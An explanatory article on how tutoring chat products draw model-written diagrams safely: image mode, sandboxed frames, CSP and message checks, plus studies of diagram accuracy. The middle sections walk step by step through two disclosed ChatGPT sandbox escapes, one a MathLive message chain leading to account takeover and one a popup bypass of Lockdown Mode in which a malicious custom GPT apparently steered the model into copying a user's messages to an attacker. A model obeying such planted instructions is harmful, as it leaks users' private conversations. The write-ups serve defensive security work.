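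Snyk's advice about isolated containers applies here too, and the converter also needs limits on time and memory. Without those limits, the drawing with a billion shapes would slow the service for everybody, whereas in image mode it affects only the people who open that chat. A flaw in the converter's code could be worse, because an attacker might use it to take over the server. For a product that already works in a browser, image mode is usually the better choice, and the PNG is most useful for downloads and emails.

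### What students lose

An SVG in an img element can't use the page's fonts or download any. The browser substitutes another font without a warning, which may make a label wide enough to run over the edge of a shape. Developers can embed a font in the SVG, or ask the model to use common fonts and leave some space around the text. The page's style rules don't apply to the drawing either, so black lines that look fine on a white background can disappear in dark mode unless the SVG includes its own background.

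Blind students lose more than others when a diagram is loaded as an image. In live markup, the labels 3, 4 and 5 are text in the page, and a screen reader may be able to read them aloud. In image mode, as with a PNG, the screen reader has only the description in the alt attribute. WHATWG's *Embedded content* treats this description as a replacement for the image. An empty description marks the image as decorative or redundant, so a screen reader may skip the triangle.

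A list of labels is a poor replacement for a diagram because it doesn't show which side each label belongs to. A useful description would be: "Right triangle. The two shorter sides are labelled 3 and 4, and the longest side is labelled 5." The model can write this along with the drawing, but it may make mistakes, and a hidden instruction can influence the description as easily as the picture. In an exercise, the description should include only what the drawing shows. If the longest side is labelled with a question mark, stating its length would give away the answer.

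Long descriptions work better as text beneath the diagram, where every student can read them and compare them with the picture. They need no sanitizer if the page displays them as plain text.

Students also can't select a label, search for it with the browser or click on a side. Developers can write their own controls around the picture, such as answer buttons or a zoom control. But image mode has no setting that lets the model's script run, so it can't display a triangle with draggable corners.

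## Interactive previews in sandboxed frames: two ChatGPT escapes

A triangle with draggable corners needs a script to calculate the new side lengths, redraw the polygon and update the labels each time a student moves a corner. Image mode never runs scripts, so products with interactive visuals, such as Claude and Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo, need another way to contain the model's code. The usual choice is a sandboxed frame, where the script runs but the browser treats the drawing as a page from a different site.

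Researchers escaped from sandboxed preview frames in ChatGPT twice in 2026. Both times the browser correctly kept the frame separate from the chat page. One escape used permissions that OpenAI had given the frame, and the other used a maths library running in the page around it.

### What the frame is allowed to do

A page can fill an iframe with HTML through the frame's srcdoc attribute. Without further restrictions, that HTML has the origin of the page around it, so its script can reach the student's account. The sandbox attribute gives the frame an opaque origin, which matches no other site's, and also blocks scripts, forms and popups. The developer then restores individual abilities by adding permissions to the attribute, as Rocket Validator, a service that checks web pages for errors, explains. A slider needs only one:

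```
<iframe sandbox="allow-scripts" srcdoc="(the model's HTML)"></iframe>
```

A script in this frame can move the triangle's corners but can't read the conversation or the student's cookies. (As with an image's description, it is safer to set srcdoc as a property than to build the tag from text.)

The main permissions are:

| Permission | What it allows | Needed for a slider? |
|---|---|---|
| allow-scripts | Running JavaScript | Yes |
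| allow-same-origin | Keeping the document's real origin instead of an opaque one | No |
| allow-forms | Submitting forms | No |
| allow-popups | Opening new windows and tabs | No |
| allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox | Opening them without the frame's restrictions | No |
| allow-modals | Dialog boxes that halt the page until the user closes them | No |
| allow-downloads | Starting downloads | No |
| allow-top-navigation | Replacing the whole chat page with another | No |

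Combining allow-scripts with allow-same-origin can make the sandbox useless. With both permissions, a srcdoc frame keeps the chat page's origin, so its script can access that page, delete the sandbox attribute from its own frame and reload without restrictions. Mozilla strongly discourages the combination and shows a warning in the browser's developer console.

A developer can easily add the second permission, allow-same-origin, just to fix an error. Suppose the model writes a geometry game that saves the student's score in the browser's local storage. The game fails because an opaque origin has no local storage, and adding the permission removes the error.

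Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, publishes a chat interface called chat-ui. According to the record of a code change, *Grant artifact preview iframes safe capabilities*, some model-written games silently failed because chat-ui's preview frame lacked permissions. The developers let the frame capture the mouse pointer and sense a phone's tilt, but still denied it the page's origin, popups, downloads, the camera and the microphone. They also wrote browser tests for both the allowed and the blocked capabilities.

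They decided against allowing dialog boxes because their previews open automatically when somebody opens a shared chat, and a script that displayed one dialog after another would make the whole tab unusable. The frame can't read the chat page, but it may share a process with it, so a script stuck in an endless loop could freeze both.

### Stopping the frame from sending data out

A sandboxed frame can still load images and contact other servers, so the model's code could send out the student's name. A CSP inside the frame can block these requests. Nuxt's *CSP & build pipeline*, the documentation of a toolkit for building chat apps, describes a strict default. The frame can run only its own inline script, display only images and styles that came with it, and exchange messages with the page around it. A similar policy for the triangle would be:

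```
default-src 'none'; script-src 'unsafe-inline'; style-src 'unsafe-inline'; img-src data:
```

The first rule blocks everything that the others don't allow. `'unsafe-inline'` lets a frame run scripts written in its own markup. This would be dangerous in the chat page, but it is reasonable here because the preview is meant to run those scripts.

Under this policy, a script can still leak the student's name by sending the frame to a new address that contains it. The chat page has to prevent that with its own CSP, whose frame-src rule limits which sites its frames may load.

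Willison has experimented with letting the user decide which requests to allow. When the CSP blocks a request, the frame reports the address to the chat page, which offers to add it to the list of permitted servers. This is useful for a programmer testing an app. But a student who wants the graph to work will probably agree, so a tutoring site should refuse the request without asking.

### Passing messages through the boundary

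A frame often has to send data to the page that contains it. If the drawing grows taller, for example, the page needs the new height to make room for it. The browser function postMessage lets the two documents exchange data even though neither can read the other. Willison (2026) used it in *Seamless Sandboxed Iframe Prototype* to make a frame adjust its height to fit its content.

The page has to check both who sent a message and what the message contains. Browsers report the origin of every opaque frame as `null`, so the origin can't distinguish the triangle from another preview further up the chat. The page can instead compare the sender with the frame it created:

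```
window.addEventListener("message", (event) => {
  if (event.source !== frame.contentWindow) return;
  const height = Number(event.data?.height);
  if (height > 0) frame.style.height = Math.min(height, 800) + "px";
});
```

The second line ignores messages from anywhere else. The next two lines accept only a positive number and cap it at 800 pixels. Even an attacker who controls all the code in the frame can only change the frame's height through this listener.

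### Why chat apps use two frames

ChatGPT and Claude can also display small apps written by other companies, such as a map or a property listing. Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Two Iframes*, explains why they put each app in a frame inside another frame. Barthelet is the technology chief of a company that hosts such apps, and arrives at the design by ruling out simpler ones:

- A srcdoc frame inherits the chat page's CSP. ChatGPT's policy requires each script to carry a code that the server generates for that request, so the app's scripts wouldn't run.
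- If OpenAI loosened the policy, the scripts would run with ChatGPT's origin and could read its stored data.
- A sandbox with an opaque origin would protect that data, but the app would have no storage of its own.
- If the frame loaded each app from its developer's server, OpenAI would have to add every developer's domain to its frame-src rule.

The two-frame design gives the app an origin that belongs neither to the chat site nor to the app's developer. Casas, in *I Reverse Engineered ChatGPT Apps Iframe Sandbox*, describes how it works:

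1. The chat page loads a small, fixed page in the outer frame, from a separate domain that its CSP allows.
2. This loader signals that it is ready, and the chat page sends it the app's HTML and the app's CSP settings in a message.
3. The loader creates the inner frame and puts the HTML into it.
4. From then on, the loader relays messages between the app and the chat page.

Barthelet adds that the company can serve the same loader from a different subdomain for each app, so one app can't read another's stored data. For Claude, the developer can calculate a subdomain from the address of the app's server, as Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* shows.

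This design is now part of a shared standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI assistants to outside tools, and its MCP Apps extension lets those tools display interactive pages in a chat. Contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and MCP-UI, an earlier project with the same aim, proposed the extension in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each app lists the outside domains it needs, and the chat product turns the list into a CSP. If an app lists none, the product must block outside connections, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Apps Spec 2026*. The product must also check and log the messages from its frames.

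Casas notes that the standard requires both allow-scripts and allow-same-origin on the outer frame. This combination is safe here because the loader has a different origin from the chat site. It would be unsafe if a company served the loader from its main domain.

The outer frame matters more for security because browsers apply its restrictions to everything inside it, so the inner frame can't have a permission that the outer one lacks.

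### A graph, a keyboard and a shared link

ChatGPT's Preview feature can turn a block of HTML in a reply into a small working page, which runs in a sandboxed frame on a separate web address. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) reports how researchers at Parameter Labs, part of a security company, used a preview to take over the account of anyone who opened a shared chat. They first confirmed that the preview couldn't read the page around it, then looked for something in that page that would accept messages from the preview.

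They found it in ChatGPT's interactive graphs. Drawing one loads MathLive, a library for entering and displaying formulas, into the main page. MathLive has an on-screen keyboard for mathematical symbols, which other frames can control by sending messages. The attack combined a graph and a preview in one conversation:

1. The graph loads MathLive, which starts listening for keyboard messages in the main page.
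2. The preview sends MathLive a new keyboard layout that contains the attacker's HTML. MathLive accepts it without checking who sent it.
3. The preview sends a second message telling MathLive to show the keyboard.
4. MathLive inserts the layout into the chat page with innerHTML. A helper function that looked like a sanitizer only marked the text as trusted and passed it on unchanged.
5. Browsers don't run script elements that arrive through innerHTML, so the attacker's HTML contains a new frame instead. The frame has no sandbox attribute, and because the chat page created it, it has ChatGPT's origin.
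6. ChatGPT's CSP still blocks scripts written in the markup, but it allows scripts from YouTube. One YouTube address repeated part of the request in its reply, in a form that browsers would run as script. The new frame loads the attacker's code from there.

The code could then do whatever the user could do on ChatGPT's website. KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the code read the session token, listed the recent chats, opened a private one that had never been shared with the attacker, and sent an excerpt to an outside server. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, adds that the code could send the data out in an image request, as in the Markdown leaks.

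The researchers had to do some work to turn the attack into an ordinary link. The first version required the victim to connect a ChatGPT app that the researchers controlled. The second put the preview in an attached HTML file, but sharing the conversation kept the attachment and dropped the graph, so MathLive never loaded and nothing was listening for the messages. The version that worked had a graph in one reply and the preview in a later one.

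In the most reliable version, the victim opened the link and pressed the Preview button. The researchers then got the preview to open by itself, so opening the link was enough. They reproduced this automatic version three times in a separate account, including once after a forced reload, and their test alert appeared after about four and a half seconds. Three runs are too few to estimate the attack's success rate, but they show that it worked outside the researchers' own account.

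Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October 2026 and OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). OpenAI reproduced the attack and raised its severity to P1, the most serious level. Parameter tested the attack only on its own accounts and reports no criminal use of the flaw. OpenAI paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison thought "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

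After the fix, ChatGPT's page rejected the messages that the attack relied on. Blocking YouTube alone would have been a weaker repair, because an attacker could still have put HTML into the real ChatGPT page, as in the SVG flaw of 2025, and might later have found another permitted site that returned script. Many large sites have to allow scripts from a few outside companies, so their security also depends on those companies' servers.

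### What Lockdown Mode restricts

The second escape defeated Lockdown Mode, a setting OpenAI designed to prevent data leaks. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for organizations, including those using ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT for Teachers. It reached personal accounts in June. OpenAI says the setting is for a small number of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams, and that most users don't need it.

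OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting changes. ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages. It can't use Deep Research, act on websites in Agent Mode or download files for analysis. Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel. ChatGPT may also stop displaying images in ordinary replies, although users can still upload and generate them.

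The image restriction targets the route used in the Markdown leaks. A product with a similar setting could still show diagrams in image mode, because diagrams in that mode make no outside requests.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop prompt injection. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's answer, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents every data leak. But its restrictions are fixed rules, so they don't depend on a model recognizing an attack. In June, Willison (2026) praised this approach in *OpenAI Help*, but pointed out that the need for such a mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

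### A popup that escaped the sandbox

The security company Check Point found that an HTML preview could get around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode by opening a popup, and published its report on 5 November. Duggan (2026) describes the report in detail in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*.

ChatGPT ran each preview in two nested sandboxed frames. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the sandbox kept the preview away from ChatGPT's cookies and local storage, and the user had to approve any contact with an outside server. But the frames had both popup permissions in the table above, so a preview could open a window free of the sandbox's restrictions.

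OpenAI had tried to control this by replacing `window.open`, the browser function that opens a popup, with a version that prompted the user first. But every frame gets its own set of the browser's built-in functions. Check Point's preview created another frame inside itself and used that frame's original `window.open` to open a popup without a prompt. The popup was outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode's limits on outside requests no longer applied.

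Browsers usually block popups unless the user has just clicked something, but ChatGPT Classic, the desktop app, allowed them without a click. Check Point exploited this with a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with instructions written by another user. As the victim chatted with it, their messages went to an attacker's server. The preview couldn't read the chat around it, so the instructions presumably made the model copy the messages into the preview's code. If so, the attack needed both the popup and a model that followed those instructions.

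Check Point also demonstrated a popup in the desktop app with ChatGPT's icon and a title the attacker chose, which could pass for a software update. In another demonstration, the attack signed the user out and showed a fake login page. According to iGuRu.gr's Greek news report *Κενό ασφαλείας στο ChatGPT* (2026), the desktop app still required a click before it downloaded a malicious file, and the basic technique wasn't limited to the desktop. Duggan notes that in a web browser, a shared chat could start a download automatically, even for someone without a ChatGPT account.

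OpenAI removed both popup permissions from the outer frame and told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that the flaw was fixed. Check Point confirmed in a retest that the method no longer worked. Removing the permissions was a better defence than replacing `window.open`, because the browser now blocks the popup whichever copy of the function the script uses. Changing the outer frame is enough, since the frames inside it inherit its restrictions.

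Check Point's report describes no real attacks. It also doesn't include the date OpenAI set the permissions, so the vulnerability may have existed for as long as the seven months since previews launched in February.

### Where each boundary failed

Check Point told The Hacker News that the popup and MathLive attacks used different flaws in the same component (*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). OpenAI's September repair blocked the popups but still let the preview send messages, so it didn't prevent the October attack.

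Neither attack broke the browser's separation between origins. In Check Point's attack, the browser followed the permissions it was given. In Parameter's attack, the preview stayed inside its frame, and MathLive, which ran with the chat page's full privileges, created a new frame for the attacker. Browsers do sometimes have flaws in this separation, which their developers would have to fix, but OpenAI could fix both of these problems itself.

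Because of this difference, developers testing a frame have to do more than check that a preview can't read the chat page, since ChatGPT's preview passes that check. They also have to list every permission the frame has and find all code in the page that listens for messages, including code in libraries that load only when somebody asks for a graph.

A static image would have broken both attacks, though it wouldn't have removed every weakness in them:

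| Link in the attack | If the page displayed only static images |
|---|---|
| A graph loads MathLive into the chat page | Removed, unless the page needs MathLive for something else |
| The preview sends messages to MathLive | Removed, because an image can't run script |
| MathLive accepts messages from any sender and inserts their HTML | The flaw remains, but the preview can't exploit it |
| The CSP allows scripts from YouTube | Unchanged |
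| A malicious GPT steers the model | Unchanged |
| The preview's script creates a frame and opens a popup | Removed |
| The popup escapes the sandbox | Removed |

The third row depends on what else is in the page. Parameter's first version sent its messages from a ChatGPT app. A product that displayed diagrams as images but still allowed such apps would have remained vulnerable to that version if its code accepted messages from untrusted senders.

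### When a frame is worth the risk

Even with two escapes in two months, ChatGPT's sandboxed frames were safer than live markup would have been. On DeepSeek's site and in Open WebUI, a single piece of markup ran with the site's origin as soon as the page displayed it. To escape ChatGPT's sandbox, Parameter needed a listener that accepted messages from any sender, an unsafe insertion and a usable script source, all available in a shared chat. Check Point's popup escaped the sandbox but didn't get ChatGPT's origin, so it couldn't call the account's functions as Parameter's script did.

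A frame also makes possible something that image mode can't do at all. Dragging a corner and watching the longest side change may teach a student more than a fixed 3-4-5 triangle does. If the lesson depends on this, the developer can keep the risk fairly low:

- The frame has allow-scripts and no other permission.
- Its CSP blocks all outside files, and the chat page's frame-src rule stops it from moving to another site.
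- The chat page accepts only a height from it.
- The page first shows the triangle as an image, and loads the frame only when the student presses a button.

The last measure would have prevented the automatic version of Parameter's attack, but not the version in which the victim pressed Preview. It also keeps a runaway script from freezing a saved chat as soon as somebody opens it.

Many interactive school diagrams don't need scripts written by the model. A company could write one draggable triangle itself and ask the model only for the side lengths and labels. This resembles how Figma redraws imported drawings, with the interaction added by the company's own code. The model can then offer only the kinds of diagram the company has built. The company's own components also need care, since ChatGPT's graph brought MathLive into the page. If the company puts the triangle in a sandboxed frame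 too, a flaw in one of the triangle's libraries won't expose the account.

The frame does make the test diagram's password request more dangerous. In image mode, the request is a line of text, and the student has nowhere in the picture to type. In a frame, an attacker can add a working text box and a script that reads whatever the student enters. The script can't use the student's account, and a strict CSP and frame-src rule block the usual ways of sending the password out. If the developer omits either one, the attacker can receive the password.

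## How educational chat products draw diagrams

The harm a hostile drawing can do in a tutoring product depends on what the model writes, which program renders it, and what reaches the student's screen. Developers have made very different choices. Two university projects render the drawing on a server. Khanmigo and Claude offer diagrams that students can drag or click, but their makers have published little about how they keep these diagrams from doing harm. All of these products also have to deal with incorrect diagrams, which are common even without an attack.

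### Pictures drawn on a server

BoilerSketch is a tablet tutor for early programming courses, built at Purdue University. Dickey, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *BoilerSketch*, designed it for questions that are easier to answer with a picture, such as the order in which an algorithm visits the branches of a tree. It handles such a question in four steps:

1. The model writes a short explanation. Its instructions forbid runnable code and direct help with debugging.
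2. A separate call to the model, with its own instructions, asks for a diagram in Mermaid and nothing else.
3. The server extracts the Mermaid code, validates it and converts it to an image with mermaid-cli, the command-line version of Mermaid.
4. The tablet shows the image with the explanation. The student doesn't see the Mermaid code.

Dickey and colleagues chose Mermaid because free-form pictures had been too unreliable for teaching, but this also helps with security. The server expects a single block in a small language, so it can discard everything else in the reply. A valid block can still be harmful, since Cursor leaked data through an image in a valid Mermaid label. Dickey and colleagues don't explain what their validation checks for.

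The BoilerSketch paper also calls the result an image without specifying whether it is a PNG or an SVG, or how the tablet app displays it. This matters because an SVG inserted into a web page as markup would lose the protection it has when loaded as an image. PNG is probably the better choice for anyone copying the design, since BoilerSketch's students enlarge the diagrams, save them and draw on them, and a PNG allows all three.

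In spring 2025, twenty teaching assistants and one instructional specialist spent 45 minutes using BoilerSketch as if they were students. Fourteen of the 21 rated it at least moderately helpful for understanding concepts, and fourteen rated it at least moderately useful for typical support tasks, though most of these ratings were only "moderately". Some worried that an answer could look broadly right but miss the misunderstanding behind a student's question.

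The evaluation measured neither the accuracy of the diagrams nor what students learned from them. It is reasonable evidence that experienced staff would accept such a tool, but of little else. BoilerSketch is also meant for staffed labs, where students, unlike those alone at home, have a teaching assistant who watches several conversations and corrects bad answers.

*Interactive Sketchpad* (Lee, Chen and Liang, 2025) uses GPT-4o to decide whether a maths problem needs a picture and, if so, to write a Python program that plots it. OpenAI's Code Interpreter runs the program and produces an image file. The image appears in the chat and on a whiteboard, where the student can draw on it with a stylus and send a screenshot back for comments.

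Unlike Mermaid, Python can read files and contact other computers, so it has to run somewhere well isolated. But the student's browser receives only the finished picture. Students can open a menu to read the program, which is harmless as long as the page displays it as text.

If a program fails, the model tries different code until something runs. This catches crashes but not mistakes in the drawing, because a program that shades the wrong area under a curve still runs without errors.

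Seven undergraduates solved problems with both Interactive Sketchpad and ChatGPT, then rated Interactive Sketchpad's visuals 4.71 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for clarity. The sample was small, and Lee, Chen and Liang had recruited students who were not experts in every topic. A student who needs help with an integral may well miss an error in its graph.

### How often a diagram is wrong without an attacker

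Lee, Feng and colleagues tested accuracy more directly in their study of Khan Academy hints. Each prompt gave GPT-4o drawing instructions, a worked example from the same topic with its SVG, and a new problem with the text of its hint. GPT-4o wrote the SVG for the new hint, and later checked a pixel version of the drawing using questions based on Khan Academy's own diagram for that hint.

Scores varied widely by topic. Drawings for multiplying by 2 or 4 passed 92% of the questions about meaning, while those for comparing fractions passed 56%. Khan Academy's original diagrams should have passed all of the same fraction questions, because the questions described them, but they passed only 72%. The fraction scores therefore reflect mistakes by the checker as well as mistakes in the drawings.

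In one case the checker scored the worse diagram higher. The hint compared 1/2 with 2/2. Khan Academy's diagram labelled each half of the full circle as 1/2, so a child could see that two halves make a whole. GPT-4o's diagram lacked these labels but passed all ten questions, while Khan Academy's failed eight.

Overall scores fell from 80% to 74% for meaning and from 76% to 68% for layout when GPT-4o had to write the hint as well as draw the diagram. Some of those diagrams were cut off because the viewBox, the SVG attribute that sets the visible area, had the wrong dimensions. In a counting exercise, this could lead a child to count the wrong number of circles.

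Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, compared drawing by code with image generators on 400 school diagrams from biology, chemistry, physics and maths. They used text-recognition software to find out how many of the requested labels appeared exactly as they should:

| Method | Labels reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| Code written by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% to 97% |
| Commercial image generators | 59% to 74% |
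| Open image generators | 11% to 19% |

Code handles labels well because the model supplies the word and an ordinary font draws it. But reviewers gave the code-drawn diagrams about 2 out of 5 for visual appeal, and the ones from image generators about 4. Kukreja and colleagues tried to combine reliable labels with visual appeal by having an image generator restyle a code-drawn diagram, and 92% of the labels survived.

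These figures measure whether labels are spelled correctly, not whether the geometry is right. A model that drew the 3-4-5 triangle with the 3 and the 4 on the wrong sides would still get full marks.

Models do much worse in tests of geometry. *TriGeoBench* (2026) measured how well they could redraw geometry figures in TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents. GPT-5.4's code produced a picture 95.6% of the time, but human judges considered only 43.9% of its figures correct. Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026), when they gave eleven models written descriptions of 2,920 diagrams from maths competitions. GPT-5.4 often wrote needlessly complicated code with miscalculated coordinates, and this code ran without an error but drew the wrong figure.

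By contrast, 29% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts produced no picture, though when its code worked, its drawings matched the outlines of the originals better than any other model's. A tutor can handle a missing picture by trying again or giving the hint in words. A wrong picture that looks finished is more harmful, because nothing prompts the software to redraw it or the student to question it.

These results don't measure the error rate of any particular tutor. Competition diagrams are harder than most school diagrams, redrawing a complicated figure is different from illustrating a hint, and newer models may do better than GPT-5.4. *Exploring Agentic Workflows for Generating High Quality Math Visual Aids* (Malik, Khetan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier success rate of 73.9% for middle-school problems with detailed descriptions. If a tutor did that well, a student who saw four diagrams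 in an evening would still see about one wrong diagram on average. A company therefore needs a way to catch wrong diagrams even if it expects no attacks.

### Checking the drawing before it appears

Malik and colleagues used models to draw, check and repair diagrams. One model drew a diagram in TikZ, and another wrote four questions about its accuracy and clarity, with the answers expected for a correct diagram. Further model calls answered the questions from the drawing, compared those answers with the expected ones, and turned any failures into feedback for a new attempt.

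The models were better at finding faults than at fixing them. Only 30% of the diagrams passed at first, and none of the others passed after one redrawing. One task was to draw boxes hanging from a balanced bar. The checker flagged a box that overlapped the upright support, but the boxes in the new version were still unevenly spaced. Human reviewers' average score rose from 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5 after two rounds.

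People agreed with the checker's judgments 97% of the time when they and the checker had both the picture and the code, compared with 81% when they had only the code and 68% when they had only the picture. A company that sends students only pixels should therefore keep the code until it has checked the diagram.

The 3-4-5 triangle from the first example shows why the code helps. Its corners are at (20, 140), (180, 140) and (20, 20), so a short program can calculate the sides:

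```
bottom:   180 - 20            = 160    160 / 40 = 4
left:     140 - 20            = 120    120 / 40 = 3
slanted:  √(160² + 120²)      = 200    200 / 40 = 5
```

The program can then compare each length with the nearest label and reject a drawing that labels the slanted side 6. A model that works from the pixels has to estimate the lengths and label positions, and Malik and colleagues found that models were poor at counting objects and judging distances in pictures.

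*DiagramIR* (2025) describes a more general version of this check. A model translates TikZ code into a standard description of the diagram, and ordinary software checks that description against fixed rules, such as that the drawing fits on the canvas and its outlines are closed. The results agreed with human reviewers more closely than a model's own judgments did. The method still relies on a model to translate the code correctly, and the rules catch only mistakes that somebody anticipated.

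Rules that check only the drawing also can't ensure that it matches the question. A correctly labelled 3-4-5 triangle would pass even if the question was about a 5-12-13 triangle. To catch that, the program needs the values from the question as well.

### Verified components first

Math Magic, a maths product for children, starts from those values. In *Beyond Static Diagrams*, its developers describe a system that uses model-written diagrams only as a last resort. Their rule is to use "the least powerful UI tier capable of correctly teaching the current concept", where UI means the user interface. In practice, the product tries three options in order:

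1. It looks for an interactive component that its engineers have already written and tested. For a counting question, this might be a set of cookies that the child taps one at a time. The question supplies the number of cookies.
2. If none is ready-made for the question, a fixed program writes a short description that selects and configures parts from a tested collection. For 1/4 + 2/5, it chooses two bars, one divided into fourths and the other into fifths.
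3. If nothing in the collection fits, a model writes a new visual in HTML, CSS (the web's styling language) and SVG.

In the first two options, the model writes no markup, so an attacker who manipulates it can't add a script to the drawing of the cookies, and the model can't miscount them. The model has less control than it would if it filled in the values of a template, because the values come directly from the question.

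The fixed program can also return no picture. A picture that explains how to multiply fractions could mislead a child who is adding them, even though both are fraction problems. The developers would rather show no picture than one that conveys the wrong meaning.

When a model does write the visual, the product sanitizes it and isolates it in the browser, though the developers don't say how they isolate it. The visual can't change the question, the correct answer or the child's marks. These safeguards don't make the visual accurate, and the developers acknowledge that nothing automatically checks the shapes and labels before a child sees them. They rely on instructions to the model and repeated testing instead.

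They plan to have the model first propose a structured description of the picture, including the numbers it will use, the relationship it will show and the value it must hide. Software would compare this description with the question before drawing anything. For the triangle, it could check that 3² + 4² = 5² and reject a description that gives the longest side as 6.

Hand-written components can also have teaching flaws. For example, one that compares two numbers might show the "less than" sign before the child has worked out which is smaller. Engineers can correct this mistake for every question with one fix, but each model-written visual may contain a new mistake.

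*Beyond Static Diagrams* is a company's account of its own product, and it does not report how often the model has to draw or how often it gets the maths wrong. The approach also takes a lot of engineering, which may be too much for a small team covering a wide range of subjects. But school maths is repetitive, so a few dozen well-made components could cover a large share of a year's questions.

### What Khanmigo and Claude disclose

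Khan Academy added interactive diagrams to its tutor, Khanmigo, for the 2026 school year. Until then, Khanmigo could respond only in text, according to Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice*. It can now determine when a visual would help and generate one with Google's Gemini models. If a student drags a line segment on a graph, Khanmigo responds to where the student put it.

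Carter (2026) reports in *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms* that Google's engineers helped define what makes a good diagram and assessed the results for relevance, helpfulness and clarity. They also built a way for students to give feedback. Carter doesn't publish the scores or an error rate.

Neither Khan Academy nor Google explains in these announcements how Khanmigo restricts what its diagrams can do. They don't say whether Gemini writes markup and scripts or only supplies values to components that Khan Academy wrote, and they don't mention a sandboxed frame or limits on outside requests. They wrote the announcements for schools and the general public, so the omission isn't evidence of a weakness, but a school district would have to ask Khan Academy for these details before it could assess the risk.

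Anthropic introduced Claude's custom visuals on 12 March 2026 in *Claude adesso può creare tabelle interattive, diagrammi e visualizzazioni* (2026), an announcement on its Italian site. Anthropic's help page *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork* explains that Claude builds them in HTML and displays them within its reply. Users can move sliders and press buttons, and some clicks send Claude a follow-up question. In Anthropic's *Visualize the mechanism behind an explanation mid-chat*, a student asks why a planet can't move fast throughout its orbit. Claude produces three linked views, controlled by one slider, that show the planet slowing as it moves away from the sun.

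None of these three pages explains how Anthropic contains the HTML. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an isolated container for code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. That container protects the servers and doesn't apply to a visual running on a student's computer.

In *Claude's Visualize Feature Is Broken*, Nayyer reports an error message from spring 2026 that mentioned an "MCP app" and included a request to check that the user's network wasn't blocking claudemcpcontent.com. Anthropic's developer documentation gives that domain as the separate origin for outside companies' apps, which suggests that Claude's visuals loaded from there too. The message doesn't show which permissions a visual has, which servers it can contact, or whether Anthropic still loads visuals this way.

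More is known about artifacts, the pages that Claude users can save and publish. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* found that each web artifact had its own origin. The testers tried five ways of contacting an outside server from an artifact, and the browser blocked all five. Custom visuals are a different feature, so these results may not apply to them, but someone could test them the same way.

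Two of the documented features would be worth examining in such a test. The first is a button that sends Claude a question. It needs some way to pass text from the visual to the conversation, which gives the visual more access than a message reporting its height. Anthropic doesn't explain whether a script could send text this way without a click. The second is the option to download a visual as an SVG or HTML file, which then opens without the chat product's protections. Copying the visual as a static image is safer for a student's notes.

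Here is how the systems compare:

| System | What the model writes | Where it becomes a picture | What reaches the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoilerSketch | Mermaid | The university's server | An image of undisclosed format |
| Interactive Sketchpad | Python | OpenAI's Code Interpreter | An image file, with the code in a menu |
| Khan Academy hints study | SVG | The researchers' own software | Nothing, because it was a laboratory test |
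| Math Magic, familiar questions | Nothing | The company's components | A tested interactive diagram |
| Math Magic, other questions | HTML, CSS and SVG | The browser, in isolation | A model-written visual |
| Khanmigo | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A diagram the student can drag |
| Claude | HTML | The web or desktop app, with undisclosed containment | An interactive visual |

### Whether students need to drag anything

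Interactive diagrams are harder to contain than images, so they should teach something that images can't. Some research suggests they can. Dickey and colleagues cite computing education research which found that visualizations help learners who engage with them actively but do little for passive viewers. Lee, Feng and colleagues cite similar evidence from maths, where encouraging students to draw and interact with diagrams strengthened their reasoning.

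Khan Academy reports early signs that its new diagrams increase engagement. It also reports that students do better on the next problem in the same skill, without Khanmigo's help. That is a sensible measure, but Khan Academy gives no numbers and doesn't describe the comparison. If it compared the new version with the old text-only Khanmigo, the improvement could come from having any diagram at all. The ratings of Interactive Sketchpad are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because students judged the hints, pictures and whiteboard together.

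None of these projects compared a draggable diagram with a fixed version of the same one, so the case for dragging depends on the more general finding about active learning. But students can be active with a static image too. In both BoilerSketch and Interactive Sketchpad, they draw on the picture and send it back for comments. A student could mark the right angle on a PNG of the 3-4-5 triangle, or sketch a line from one corner to the opposite side. The company has to write the drawing tool, but only once, and it never has to run the model's code in the student's browser.

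Dragging has a clearer advantage when the lesson is about change. A fixed right triangle shows that sides of 3 and 4 go with a third side of 5. If students can lengthen one of the shorter sides, they may see that the longest side grows more slowly than the one they are pulling. Claude's orbit is another good example because the student asked how speed and distance change together. Even here, three or four pictures in a row might be enough, and a teacher can print them.

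Interactive diagrams are also harder to check for mistakes. A static triangle has one state, but a triangle with a slider for each of its two shorter sides, running from 1 to 10 in whole steps, has a hundred. The model's script may draw the first state correctly and mislabel others, and a reviewer who looks only at the opening picture would miss those errors. The company can test its own component in all hundred states before any student uses it, but it would have to repeat the tests for every new script a model writes.

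### Matching the design to the figure

For most school diagrams, the student only needs to see a correct figure. The safest choice is then a template that the company has written, filled with values from the question and displayed as an image. Model-written drawings are more useful for the unusual cases, and interactive ones for lessons that depend on movement:

| What the lesson needs | A suitable design |
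|---|---|
| A common fixed figure, such as a triangle or number line | The company's template, filled with values from the question |
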